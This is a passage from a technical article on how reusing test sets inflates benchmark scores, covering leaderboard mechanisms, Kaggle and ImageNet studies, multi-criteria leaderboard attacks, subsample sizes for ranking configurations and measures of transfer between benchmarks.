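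Nearly all of the attacker's random submissions in the previous example would then get the same answer, so the attacker couldn't tell which ones had done slightly better than chance. A score between 0 and 100 can rise by a full point at most about 100 times, and Blum and Hardt's proof uses this limit to count the possible histories of feedback. Fewer histories mean fewer possible models for the error bound to cover. By their formula, about 2,200 bits are enough to record everything the Ladder reveals over 10,000 submissions, whereas publishing exact scores on 4,000 items could reveal about 120,000 bits.

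The table shows how the number of items must grow with the number of submissions, k, to keep the same accuracy.

| Use of the test set | Items needed grow with |
|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | log k |
| Adaptive, exact score for every submission | k |
| Adaptive, noisy score for every submission | √k |
| Adaptive, best score so far only (Ladder) | log k |

The Ladder's guarantee is loose for realistic sizes. With 4,000 items and 10,000 submissions, the formula allows an error of more than 20 points. Blum and Hardt's simulation is better evidence that the method is useful. They adapted the attack to work better against the Ladder, and the bias was still no larger than the luckiest of k random submissions would produce.

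They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo-quality competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed. In the top ten, two entries swapped places in the final ranking and three changed order in the public one. The Ladder would therefore have done little harm to the competition, but the replay doesn't show that it would have helped, because there was little overfitting to prevent.

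The mechanism is vulnerable to participants who open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the mechanism needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### New test sets for old image benchmarks

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test whether years of reuse had done this kind of damage. Scores fell on the new sets, but the models ranked in the same order. The paper's main argument is that later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test images, so if overfitting explained their progress, their gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones.

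Improvements on the old test sets went with larger improvements on the new ones. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

The way people select images could explain the drops. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of candidates, which differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that an image showed its supposed class. Compared with the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version closest to the original in level of agreement, 3.2 points lower on a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most agreement. This 14-point range came from image selection rather than reuse of the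 original test set.

The experiment could have missed some kinds of overfitting. Recht and colleagues say that they can't exclude a roughly constant loss of accuracy that affects all models equally. As evidence against this, Arora and Zhang mention that models from before ImageNet existed, which nobody could have adapted to it, lost a comparable amount. The trend could also hide a small amount of overfitting, because harder images alone can make the gains look larger for strong models, which make few errors on the old images.

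### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's data avoid the problem of changing images. In most of its competitions, the organisers split the test items at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for all the items but see only their public score until the competition ends, when the private score decides the winner. Because both parts come from the same source, the difference between the two scores estimates overfitting directly.

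Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared these scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They studied the 34 competitions scored by accuracy most closely, at three levels of detail:

- They first plotted the public and private accuracy of every submission. If overfitting were widespread, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the two scores rose together along a line close to equality.
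- They then looked at the top tenth of submissions by public score. In two of the four most popular competitions, the scores still matched closely. In the other two they differed by about one point, but in opposite directions, and overfitting explains only a public score that is too high.
- Finally, they calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the four competitions, especially among the top submissions, and least common among each team's first submission.

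The last result is consistent with mild overfitting. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, when many probably came from the same standard software. It can also detect very small effects, since one competition had nearly 200,000 test items. Roelofs and colleagues found no large effect even in the most popular competition, which received about 35,000 submissions.

Five competitions had unusually high public scores on average. One had a split that was not properly random, another had only brain recordings from seven people as test items, and the other three had a public or private part with 209 items or fewer. Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of the five as examples of overfitting through reuse, partly because the gap between public and private scores shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

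Roelofs and colleagues set aside the smallest test sets, where theory predicts the most overfitting, so their reassuring result is mainly about large test sets. Many benchmarks for language models and agents have only a few hundred items. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, and entrants know that a hidden score will decide the prize, while researchers who publish their score on a public benchmark have neither restraint. For the 86 competitions with other scoring rules, Roelofs and colleagues had only total scores, so they couldn't separate small effects from noise.

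### Why reuse did so little damage

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may be following the Ladder without knowing it. If they use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, the scores influence later work about as little as the Ladder's answers would. This is plausible for a field that pays attention mainly to new records, but Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour it over the alternative that researchers try only a limited range of models.

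Mania and colleagues provide evidence for that alternative. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. By the formula for correlated errors in the previous section, this much agreement would reduce selection inflation by about a third.

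When models are similar, a test set can also score more of them accurately. For models with 75.6% accuracy, an exact calculation, which is much less conservative than Hoeffding's inequality, shows that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to score 257,397 models to within one percentage point with 95% probability. Accounting for the measured similarity roughly quadruples that number. Both figures assume that the models are fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues extend the theory to adaptive reuse, but the benefit then depends on the similarity among all the models a researcher might have submitted, including those nobody built.

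The number of possible answers also affects how easy it is to overfit a test set. On a task with 1,000 classes, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the score of a random submission gives little information about any one answer. Feldman and colleagues prove that, over a wide range, when there are m classes, an attacker who starts with no knowledge needs at least about m times as many submissions to overfit by a given amount.

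An attacker with a good model can overfit somewhat more by considering only the classes that the model ranks highest. Even so, Feldman and colleagues' best attack on ImageNet overfitted by only about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. This can help explain why ImageNet has stayed useful for so long, but it doesn't explain the good results in two-class Kaggle competitions such as "Dogs vs. Cats".

Arora and Zhang object that such explanations are hard to check on real benchmarks, and propose a limit on overfitting that researchers can calculate for a single model. They imagine an expert who knows everything published before the test set existed and nothing published since. If k bits are enough to tell this expert how to reproduce the model, the model is one of at most 2^k that can be described this way, and an ordinary error bound can cover them all.

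For the image classifier ResNet-152, they estimate a description length of between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they count. Its top-5 error on the ImageNet validation set, the share of images for which the right class isn't among its five best guesses, is 4.49%. They calculate that the true error is at most 7.4% to 9.5%. This rules out severe overfitting, but the true error could still be one or two points higher than the measured one. Fregonara and colleagues measured a much smaller inflation on CIFAR-10, but it came from single searches, not from years of shared use.

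### Many criteria create many ways to be best

The Ladder explanation requires a single ranking, because it relies on only new records revealing anything. Many language-model benchmarks have several tasks, and users may weight them differently. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ask what happens when a leaderboard must show the best model under any weighting of the tasks.

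The following restates one of their examples in percentages. The first model scores 90% on task A and 10% on task B, the second scores 60% on both, and the third scores 10% on A and 90% on B. With equal weights, the first model averages 50%, the second sets a new record with 60%, and the third does not beat that record with 50%. But for a user who cares only about task B, the third model is the best so far by 30 points. The leaderboard has to report this, which gives the model's builders new information about the test items.

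Allouah and Duchi measure this effect by the *frontier capacity*, the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each one beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting of the criteria. With a single score, the frontier capacity is small because a score can't rise by a fixed margin very often. If users can choose any weighting, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, so a number of criteria proportional to log k is enough for each of k submissions to become the best under some weighting. Every submission can then reveal a new score, as it would without the Ladder.

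For a fixed accuracy, the number of test items needed in the worst case is therefore

- proportional to log k, if the number of criteria stays fixed as k grows;
- proportional to √k, once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k.

The √k dependence remains even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and gives no scores, and even if the organisers fix all the weightings in advance. But it matters a lot whether users can choose freely among weightings. If they can compare models on only one task at a time, the dependence doesn't reach √k until there are about as many tasks as submissions.

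The theorem leaves the constant open, so we can't tell from it whether five or ten tasks count as many. In one of Allouah and Duchi's simulations, 36 criteria were enough for 4,096 submissions to take the lead one after another. They describe a version of the Ladder for several criteria, which keeps a new model's results only if they clearly improve on the earlier ones under some weighting of the criteria. This version restores the log k growth when the number of criteria is fixed, but the number of items it needs can still grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

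### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To test the danger on real data, Allouah and Duchi adapted the coin-flip attack to four benchmarks. Results for every item were already public, so the attack didn't require running a language model. They chose two models that tended to fail on different items. Each submission was a *router*, a rule that sends each question to one of the two models. The first routers chose at random, and the attacker then built a final router by majority vote among those that seemed to do well.

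They compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only if it was a new record. With task-profile feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all the tasks and better on at least one. They repeated each attack 250 times, randomly splitting the items into reused and held-out sets each time. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

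| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Submissions | False-winner rate, task profiles | False-winner rate, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| Average | | | | 0.952 | 0.485 |

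No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, giving task profiles instead of single scores as feedback improved the final router's average leaderboard rank on the reused items from 3.2 to 1.3, but its average held-out rank was 5.7 with either kind of feedback. The leaderboard's best score was also less accurate with task profiles. In the worst tenth of trials, the largest error was at least 8.4 points on average across the four benchmarks, compared with 4.1 points for single scores.

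The source of the difference is clearest on HELM Lite. In an average trial, the attacker saw the task profiles of nearly 13,000 random routers but almost never saw a new single-score record. A router had to beat the best real model to set a record, but it only needed a new balance between the tasks to have its task profile published.

Single-score feedback also produced false winners in nearly half the trials. Unlike the Ladder's feedback, it included every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell from 0.560 to 0.084 for single scores, but only from 0.932 to 0.668 for task profiles. Larger margins reduced both rates further, but they can also hide real progress.

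These results show a vulnerability, but Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often ordinary development runs into it. Their attacker made thousands of random submissions solely to exploit the scores. Ordinary builders try far fewer models and have other reasons for their choices, although companies that want a high rank may test many private variants, as a later section discusses. But ImageNet and Kaggle built their good record with single-score leaderboards, so that record can't show that benchmarks with many published task scores are equally safe. To find out, researchers would have to trace which task scores guided the design of later models, then test those models on fresh items.

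## Can a small random subsample find the best configuration?

A random subsample of a few hundred items usually ranks two configurations correctly if their scores differ by about three points. It is much less reliable for finding the best of many configurations, because the best one has to beat every rival on the same small sample. Choosing the items carefully helps most when there are fewer than about 100, and often stops helping when the systems being compared are better than the ones used to choose the items.

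### Estimating a score, ordering two configurations and finding the best

A *subsample* is a subset of a benchmark's items, drawn at random unless stated otherwise. How large it must be depends on what the builder wants to learn from it.

Suppose configuration A gets 73% of items right in the long run and configuration B gets 70%. The builder runs both on the same 100 items. Each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so A might score 67% and B 64%. Both estimates are six points too low, but A is still ahead. A subsample that is too small to estimate either score accurately can still be large enough to rank the two configurations. If the builder adds 28 more configurations that are as good as B, one of them may well score above A by chance, and the builder would then pick the wrong configuration.

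A wrong choice also matters less when the candidates' scores are close. A small subsample may be unlikely to reveal the best configuration, but the builder may still choose one that is only half a point worse.

### The chance of ordering two configurations correctly

For each item, subtract B's result from A's. The difference is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Its long-run average is the true gap, δ. Its square is 1 whenever the two configurations disagree, so the average square is d, the share of items on which they disagree. The variance of the difference is therefore d − δ², and the average difference over n items has a standard error of √((d − δ²)/n). With enough items this average roughly follows a normal distribution, so

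P(A finishes ahead of B) ≈ Φ(δ√n / √(d − δ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before.

If A scores three points higher than B and they disagree on 15% of items, then only A is right on 9% of items and only B is right on 6%. Then √(0.15 − 0.0009) = 0.386, and with 100 items the formula gives Φ(0.03 × 10 / 0.386) = Φ(0.78), or 78%. Only about 15 of the 100 items affect the result, because A and B score the same on the rest. The two configurations tie in about 8% of such subsamples, and the formula counts half of these ties as correct. With 250 items the probability is 89%, and with 500 it is 96%.

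If the builder tests A and B on separate random items, the variances of the two scores add up instead of partly cancelling, and the formula becomes

P(A finishes ahead of B) ≈ Φ(δ√n / √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))),

where p_A and p_B are the true accuracies. At 73% and 70%, the denominator is 0.638 instead of 0.386. The builder then needs 2.7 times as many items per configuration for the same reliability. It is easy to make this mistake by comparing a new configuration with an old score from a different subsample.

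### Thirty candidates instead of two

To extend the formula to K candidates, suppose that one is better than all the others by the same gap δ, and that every pair disagrees on the same share of items. Write z for δ√n / √(d − δ²). Then

P(the best candidate wins) ≈ ∫ φ(x) Φ(x + √2·z)^(K−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. Here x is the best candidate's own luck, and each of the K − 1 rivals has to fall short of its score. For two candidates, this gives Φ(z) again.

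The table uses a gap of three points and a disagreement of 15%. The column for separate items assumes accuracies of 73% and 70%.

| Items | Two candidates, same items | Two candidates, separate items | Best of 10, same items | Best of 30, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 68% | 37% | 20% |
| 250 | 89% | 77% | 59% | 40% |
| 500 | 96% | 85% | 80% | 65% |

With 30 candidates and a random subsample of 100 items, the best configuration gets the top score only a fifth of the time. That is better than the one in thirty expected from chance, but not much use for making a final decision. The subsample is more useful for making a shortlist. The best configuration ranks in the top five about 54% of the time with 100 items and 76% with 250.

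The closer two candidates' scores are, the more items it takes to rank them correctly. Two candidates three points apart need about 450 shared items for a 95% chance of the right order, and candidates one point apart need about 4,100.

### When the subsample is a large part of the benchmark

These formulas treat the items as draws from an unlimited supply. If the builder only wants to know which configuration would win on the full benchmark of N items, the standard error is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which is zero when the subsample includes every item.

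For a benchmark with 1,000 items, this factor is 0.95 for a subsample of 100 and 0.71 for one of 500. If A beats B by three points on the full benchmark, the correction raises the calculated chance that A also scores higher on the subsample from 78% to 79% with 100 items, and from 96% to 99% with 500. The correction therefore makes little difference until the subsample is a sizeable part of the benchmark.

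A subsample that reproduces the full benchmark's ranking almost perfectly can still pick the wrong configuration for new items, because the full benchmark is itself a sample. If two configurations have a true gap of one point and disagree on 15% of items, a 1,000-item benchmark ranks them correctly only 79% of the time.

### How small a gap can a subsample detect?

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured this using real results from 366 language models on MMLU (general knowledge) and 470 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They tested random subsets as well as several methods for choosing items. They grouped pairs of models by their difference in accuracy on the full benchmark, then calculated how often a subset put the better model ahead. Their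 measure, the *minimum detectable ability difference*, is the smallest difference at which the subset put the better model ahead at least 80% of the time.

- With 10 items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Those are the figures for the best method. Random items on MMLU needed a gap of 20 points.
- With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to order a group of 32 similar models on MMLU-Pro.
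- With about 250 items, all methods could detect differences of 2 points or less across the full range of models, and random items did about as well as chosen ones.
- With 500 items from MMLU-Pro, several methods, including random sampling, ordered models 2 points apart correctly more than 90% of the time. With 10 items, none managed more than 65%.

The group of 32 is closest to a typical search for a configuration. All were models with 8 billion parameters trained to follow instructions, and most scored between 27% and 40%. In 51% of the pairs, the two models differed by at most five points, so 25 items couldn't order them reliably enough to meet the 80% standard. The subsets could still order many of these pairs correctly, since even a coin flip would get half of them right. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of two points, which left 21% of the pairs below the standard.

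Yauney and colleagues also explain why small subsets often seem to find the best model. The top model tends to be well ahead of most others, so most of its comparisons are easy. With 25 items, the gap was larger than the detectable minimum in two thirds of the top model's comparisons in this group, but in only a third of those for a model in the middle. This advantage disappears if the leading candidates are close together, as they often are after a long search.

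### Configurations of one model

These results come from comparisons between different models. Comparing configurations of one model differs in several ways that affect how large the subsample needs to be.

The gaps are usually smaller, but configurations that share a model often fail on the same items, which makes them easier to rank. By the formula, detecting a one-point gap with 80% probability takes about 2,100 items if the two configurations disagree on 30% of them, 1,060 if they disagree on 15%, and 350 if they disagree on 5%. A small change to a prompt may alter few answers, while a new retriever gives the model different passages and may alter many. The average pair of ImageNet models in Mania and colleagues' study disagreed on 15% of items, but a builder should count the disagreements in a small first run instead of using a figure from another system.

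Randomness in the answers also adds to the disagreement. If rerunning a configuration changes its result on 8% of items, two nearly identical configurations will also disagree on about 8% of items. Averaging several runs per item reduces this noise. If new items are available, it is usually better to use the extra runs on them, because that also reduces the noise from the choice of items.

### Why most random subsets are good and a few are bad

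A builder uses only one subsample, so it matters how much subsamples differ. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this for 70 benchmarks. They measured each subset's error as the average distance, over all models, between a model's score on the subset and its score on the full benchmark. Most random subsets had small errors, but a few had much larger ones.

The reason is that models tend to fail on the same items, which gives them the shared luck Z from the formula for selection inflation. Ling and colleagues call the average error, with its sign, the *common shift*. For M models, its standard deviation is

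s = √((N − n) / (n(N − 1))) · σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M),

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. Adding more models shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/M, so averaging over a thousand models can't remove the shift.

For example, if many models each get about 70% of a 1,000-item benchmark right, and any two models' item-by-item results have a correlation of 0.5, the common shift on a random subset of 100 items has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. In about one subset in 20, the models' average score differs from their full-benchmark average by more than six points.

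To avoid these bad draws, Ling and colleagues propose a method called BestRand:

1. Draw a random pool of items four times as large as the subset needed.
2. Run five "probe" models on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets from the pool.
4. Keep the subset on which the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.

The table gives the average error in percentage points for 44 text benchmarks and 10 agent benchmarks.

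| Share of items kept | Text, random | Text, BestRand | Agents, random | Agents, BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 6.27 | 13.32 | 11.94 |
| 5% | 4.60 | 3.92 | 8.22 | 7.30 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 2.67 | 5.48 | 4.82 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 1.73 | 3.65 | 3.14 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 1.56 |

On text benchmarks, the error from random subsampling is seven times as large with 2% of the items as with 50%, exactly as the finite population correction predicts. Errors are larger on agent benchmarks, probably because these tend to have fewer items, so the same percentage gives a smaller subsample.

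In *HoloCosm*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew random subsets of three benchmarks with 10 seeds, keeping between 10% and 50% of the items. They found that individual subsets could differ substantially even where random sampling did well on average. We can estimate the size of this variation for one of the three, a driving benchmark called Bench2Drive. It has 220 items, so a fifth of it is 44. If a system succeeds on 70% of the full set, its score on a random fifth has a standard deviation of about 6.2 points across draws.

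### A shift that affects every candidate cancels out

The common shift, like the shared luck Z, can't affect which configuration comes first. Lin and colleagues prove that their method's correction can't either. The correction uses earlier models' results to estimate how hard a subset is, then adds the same number of points to every new model's score.

In their experiments on 15 benchmark set-ups, the correction reduced the average error of random subsets containing 20% of the items from 0.365 to 0.281 standard deviations of the models' true scores. But the average rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed at 0.884.

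A builder choosing a configuration should therefore be careful with methods advertised as giving better score estimates. BestRand, for example, mainly reduces the common shift. Suppose a builder compares 30 configurations on n items and uses five of the configurations as probes. The probes have to run on 4n items each and the other 25 on n, for a total of 45n runs. With the same number of runs, the builder could test all 30 configurations on 1.5n random items each, which would reduce the standard error of every comparison by about 18%. This is probably a better use of the runs, unless results for the probes already exist.

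The shift cancels completely only if it is the same for all candidates. A subset with too few long documents, for instance, understates the advantage of a configuration that handles them better than the others. The formula for two configurations already includes this error, because it affects the items on which they disagree.

### Do carefully chosen items beat random ones?

Several methods try to do better than random sampling by using results from earlier models. (Choosing whole benchmarks instead of items, as Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, does, belongs to the next section.) Two of the best-known methods work as follows:

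- *Anchor Points* groups items on which earlier models' results tend to rise and fall together. It then picks the most central item from each group.
- *tinyBenchmarks* uses item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. It groups items with similar estimates and picks one from each group.

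Both can then weight each chosen item by the size of its group.

This can help a lot when there are very few items. In Yauney and colleagues' experiments with 10 items from BIG-Bench Hard, Anchor Points could reliably order models 6 points apart, while the other methods needed a gap of about 15 points. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 18 models that process speech and other audio. The table gives the correlation between scores on the subset and on the full set of about 16,000 items.

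| Items | Random | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.559 | 0.797 |
| 30 | 0.784 | 0.884 |
| 50 | 0.856 | 0.907 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.940 |
| 200 | 0.959 | 0.952 |

By 200 items, random sampling had caught up. A method of their own, which also groups items by sound and meaning, still did better, with a correlation of 0.977. Yauney and colleagues found that Anchor Points was the worst method with 1,000 items. They suspect this is because its groups become very uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the groups contained a single item, while the largest tenth contained half of the benchmark, so a few chosen items had to represent many others.

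Other researchers question whether the choice of items helps at all. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 items per model. One of the best methods picks items at random and predicts the full score from them, using a regression fitted to earlier models' results. This reduced the average error by 37% compared with a plain average over random items, while a tinyBenchmarks method reduced it by 30%. Searching through 10,000 random subsets for the best one raised the reduction only from 37% to 42%. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, agree that the regression matters, but find that the choice of items can improve predictions further. Their method selects items that are informative about the total score and overlap little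 with each other. With results from 30 earlier models, it predicted both scores and rankings better than competing methods.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how many earlier models each team used. Yauney and colleagues had up to 300. Bowyer and colleagues had 30, but found that their item-selection method worked poorly with very few. Gan and colleagues found that, with 12, regression on random items did worse than a plain average. Lin and colleagues used six, and all five existing methods they tested ranked models less accurately on average than random sampling. Ling and colleagues used five in their main experiments, where Anchor Points had an average error of 6.41 points on text benchmarks with 20% of the items, compared with 2.11 for random sampling. A builder starting a search usually has only a few earlier results, which is when random items do best.

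A subset chosen for one measure may also be poor for others. Lin and colleagues chose subsets using one of a benchmark's metrics, then used them to estimate the others. Depending on the method, these subsets did worse than random ones in 70.5% to 97.7% of comparisons. A builder who cares about cost or citation quality as well as accuracy can use the same random subset to measure all three. *HoloCosm*'s own method, which chooses items for all metrics together, raised the average rank correlation from 0.884 for random items to 0.915. On three benchmarks with only one metric, random items ranked the models slightly better, at 0.993 against 0.988.

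### Better systems than the ones used to choose the items

Chosen subsets have the most trouble with configurations that are better than earlier ones, which are what a search is meant to find. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison using weaker models to choose the items and fit the regressions, and stronger models for the test. Most methods then did no better than a plain average over random items. One likely reason is that the regression can learn nothing from items that all the earlier models failed, although a better model may improve on exactly those items.

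The exception was a method that predicts a new model's result on every item, then corrects the average prediction using the items the model has actually answered. This correction protects the estimate when the predictions are poor. The method beat plain random sampling even for models stronger than the earlier ones, but its advantage shrank as the gap between them grew.

Ling and colleagues found the same problem when they chose items using low-scoring models and tested high-scoring ones. The average error was 2.02 points for random subsets, 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks and 5.63 for Anchor Points. BestRand had the lowest error, 1.74 points, perhaps because it uses the probes only to reject unbalanced subsets. *HoloCosm*, however, found some benefit from choosing items. When six weaker models guided the selection, the chosen subsets ranked stronger models better than random subsets did on two of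 three benchmarks, mainly when the subsets were small, and about equally well on the third.

These studies all compare models, but Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, studied 67 configurations of one system, Microsoft's Excel Agent, which carries out spreadsheet tasks from written instructions. A full benchmark run took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000. They looked for a set of 7 to 30 of the 869 tasks that could predict a configuration's score on the full benchmark.

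When Vasilescu and colleagues chose the tasks using all the configurations, the predictions looked good. When they left out the test configurations while choosing the tasks, as Cawley and Talbot recommend, the predictions became much worse. With 10 tasks and fairly complete records, the predictions explained about 40% of the variation in the scores of left-out configurations from the same period. For later configurations, with only recent records to learn from, they were sometimes worse than guessing the average score. Choosing tasks that covered more kinds of spreadsheet work often helped but didn't solve the problem. Vasilescu and colleagues recommend using such a subset only for variants from the same period, such as different settings of one base model, and choosing it again as the system changes.

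### Searching with a small subset

Automatic prompt optimisation depends heavily on small subsets. A language model proposes new prompts, the program scores them on a few examples, and the best ones guide the next proposals. With 20 examples, each one is worth five percentage points. If two prompts are three points apart and disagree on 15% of items, scoring both on the same 20 examples ranks them correctly only about 64% of the time.

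If the program uses the same 20 examples throughout, a prompt that scores well by luck stays ahead and influences later proposals, as in Bayesian optimisation. Once a prompt answers all 20 correctly, the subset can't show that another is better. Selection inflation also makes the winner's score on those examples too high.

Changing the examples each round keeps a prompt from benefiting repeatedly from the same lucky set. But if the program compares scores from different rounds, a prompt might win because its examples were easier. The program can avoid this by running the current best prompt again on the new examples, alongside its challengers. Over 10 rounds, two prompts that stay in the search would be compared on 200 different items instead of 20, and the chance of ranking them correctly from the combined results would rise from 64% to 86%.

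*Select Smarter, Not More* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called POES, which changes the subset gradually, swapping at most five of the 20 examples in a round. It favours examples likely to separate the two best prompts, since examples that both get right or both get wrong don't help rank them. It also tries to keep the subset varied, so the search doesn't focus on one kind of question.

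They tested POES on 36 reasoning and mathematics tasks, with about 200 training examples per task and a separate test set. Its prompts averaged 88.2% on the test sets, about six points above the best competing method. POES with 20 examples also matched or beat simpler methods with 30 to 50. Each test set had only about 50 items, so the results for single tasks are noisy, but the average over 36 tasks and three seeds is much more reliable.

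Changing the subset during the search was not enough by itself to produce a large gain. Ma and colleagues also tested IPOMP, an older method that adapts the examples as the search runs. In a wider comparison with the same optimiser and model, IPOMP averaged 75.4%, against 75.0% for a fixed random subset and 83.2% for POES. With a different optimiser and model, IPOMP scored 2.3 points below the fixed random subset. None of the competing methods drew a new random subset in each round and reran the best prompt on it, so we can't tell how much of POES's gain that simpler approach would achieve.

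A builder can also search in two stages. In the earlier table, the best of the 30 configurations is three points ahead of the rest, and each pair disagrees on 15% of items. Testing all 30 on 100 items takes 3,000 runs, and testing the top five on 400 new items takes 2,000 more. This finds the best configuration about 45% of the time, even if the builder ignores the first scores when making the final choice. Spreading the same 5,000 runs evenly gives each configuration about 167 items and finds the best one only 29% of the time. If the benchmark has 1,000 items, the two-stage search leaves 500 unused, and testing the winner on those gives an estimate of its score without selection inflation.

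## How do you test whether a configuration transfers to another benchmark?

To test transfer, a builder scores the same configurations on several benchmarks and picks the one that does best on one of them. The builder then compares that configuration's score on each other benchmark with the scores of the best configuration there and of a default. The calculations are simple, but most builders have only three or four benchmarks, and these may be more similar than their names suggest.

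### Regret and the share of the gain retained

*Transfer* is how well a configuration chosen on one benchmark performs on another. The basic procedure is:

1. Fix a list of configurations, including the default.
2. Run all of them on every benchmark.
3. Pick the one with the highest score on benchmark A.
4. Read off its score on benchmark B, without further tuning.
5. Repeat with each of the other benchmarks as the source.

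*STaSBO* (2026) does this for 30 configurations of Bayesian optimisation on six test problems, with ten runs of each, and reports how each problem's best configuration ranks on every other problem. But a rank doesn't show how many points the builder loses. Two other measures do:

transfer regret = best score on B − score of A's winner on B,

share of gain retained = (score of A's winner on B − default on B) / (best score on B − default on B).

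The share is 1 if the configuration that won on A is also the best on B, 0 if it only matches the default on B, and negative if it does worse than the default. When tuning on B gains almost nothing, the denominator is close to zero and the share is meaningless. Relative overtuning has the same problem.

Here is an invented example:

| Configuration | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 58 |
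| Second | 71.5 | 61 |
| Default | 64 | 52 |

Configuration First wins on benchmark A and scores 58 on benchmark B, where configuration Second scores 61, so the transfer regret is 3 points. Tuning directly on B would have gained 9 points over the default, and importing First gains 6, or 67% of that. In the other direction, Second wins on B and scores only half a point below First on A, keeping 94% of the gain there. First's drop from 72 on A to 58 on B is weak evidence about transfer, because the default also drops by 12 points.

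*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) divides the regret by the gap between the best and worst configurations. In the table the default is also the worst, so this gives 3/9, which is one minus the share retained. But if the builder added a broken configuration that scored 11 on B, the normalised regret would fall from 0.33 to 0.06, even though importing First would still lose 3 points. Measuring gains relative to a sensible default avoids this problem.

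### Why "the winner changed" is a weak finding

Two of the three pairs in the table keep their order and one reverses, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Yet First keeps two thirds of the available gain. Tau can also be high when regret is large. If ten configurations have the same order on both benchmarks except that the top two swap places, tau is 0.96, but the regret is 10 points if those two are 10 points apart on B. Unlike tau, regret depends only on the imported configuration and the best one. Mahadik and colleagues found in real searches that a positive rank correlation did not guarantee low regret.

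First and Second are also almost tied on A. If A has 400 items, the half-point gap is two items. Suppose the scores in the table are the true accuracies and First and Second disagree on 15% of items. By the formula in the previous section, First would beat Second in only about 60% of samples of 400 items from A. In the other 40%, the builder would import Second and have no regret, so the average regret is about 1.8 points instead of 3.

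*STRABLE* (2026) derives a related result: as two independent benchmarks, each made up of many datasets, grow, the disagreement between their rankings comes to depend only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. One remedy is to set an indifference margin in advance and ignore smaller differences, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes for comparing models. With a margin of one point, two configurations tie for first on A, and their regrets on B are 3 and 0. A builder who can do a few runs on B could test both there.

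Measured regret also tends to be too high. The builder picks B's best configuration by its score on B, so that score includes selection inflation, while the imported configuration's score does not. Even if all the configurations were equally good on B, the average regret would be above zero. To avoid this, the builder can choose B's best configuration on half of B's items and compare it with the imported one on the other half.

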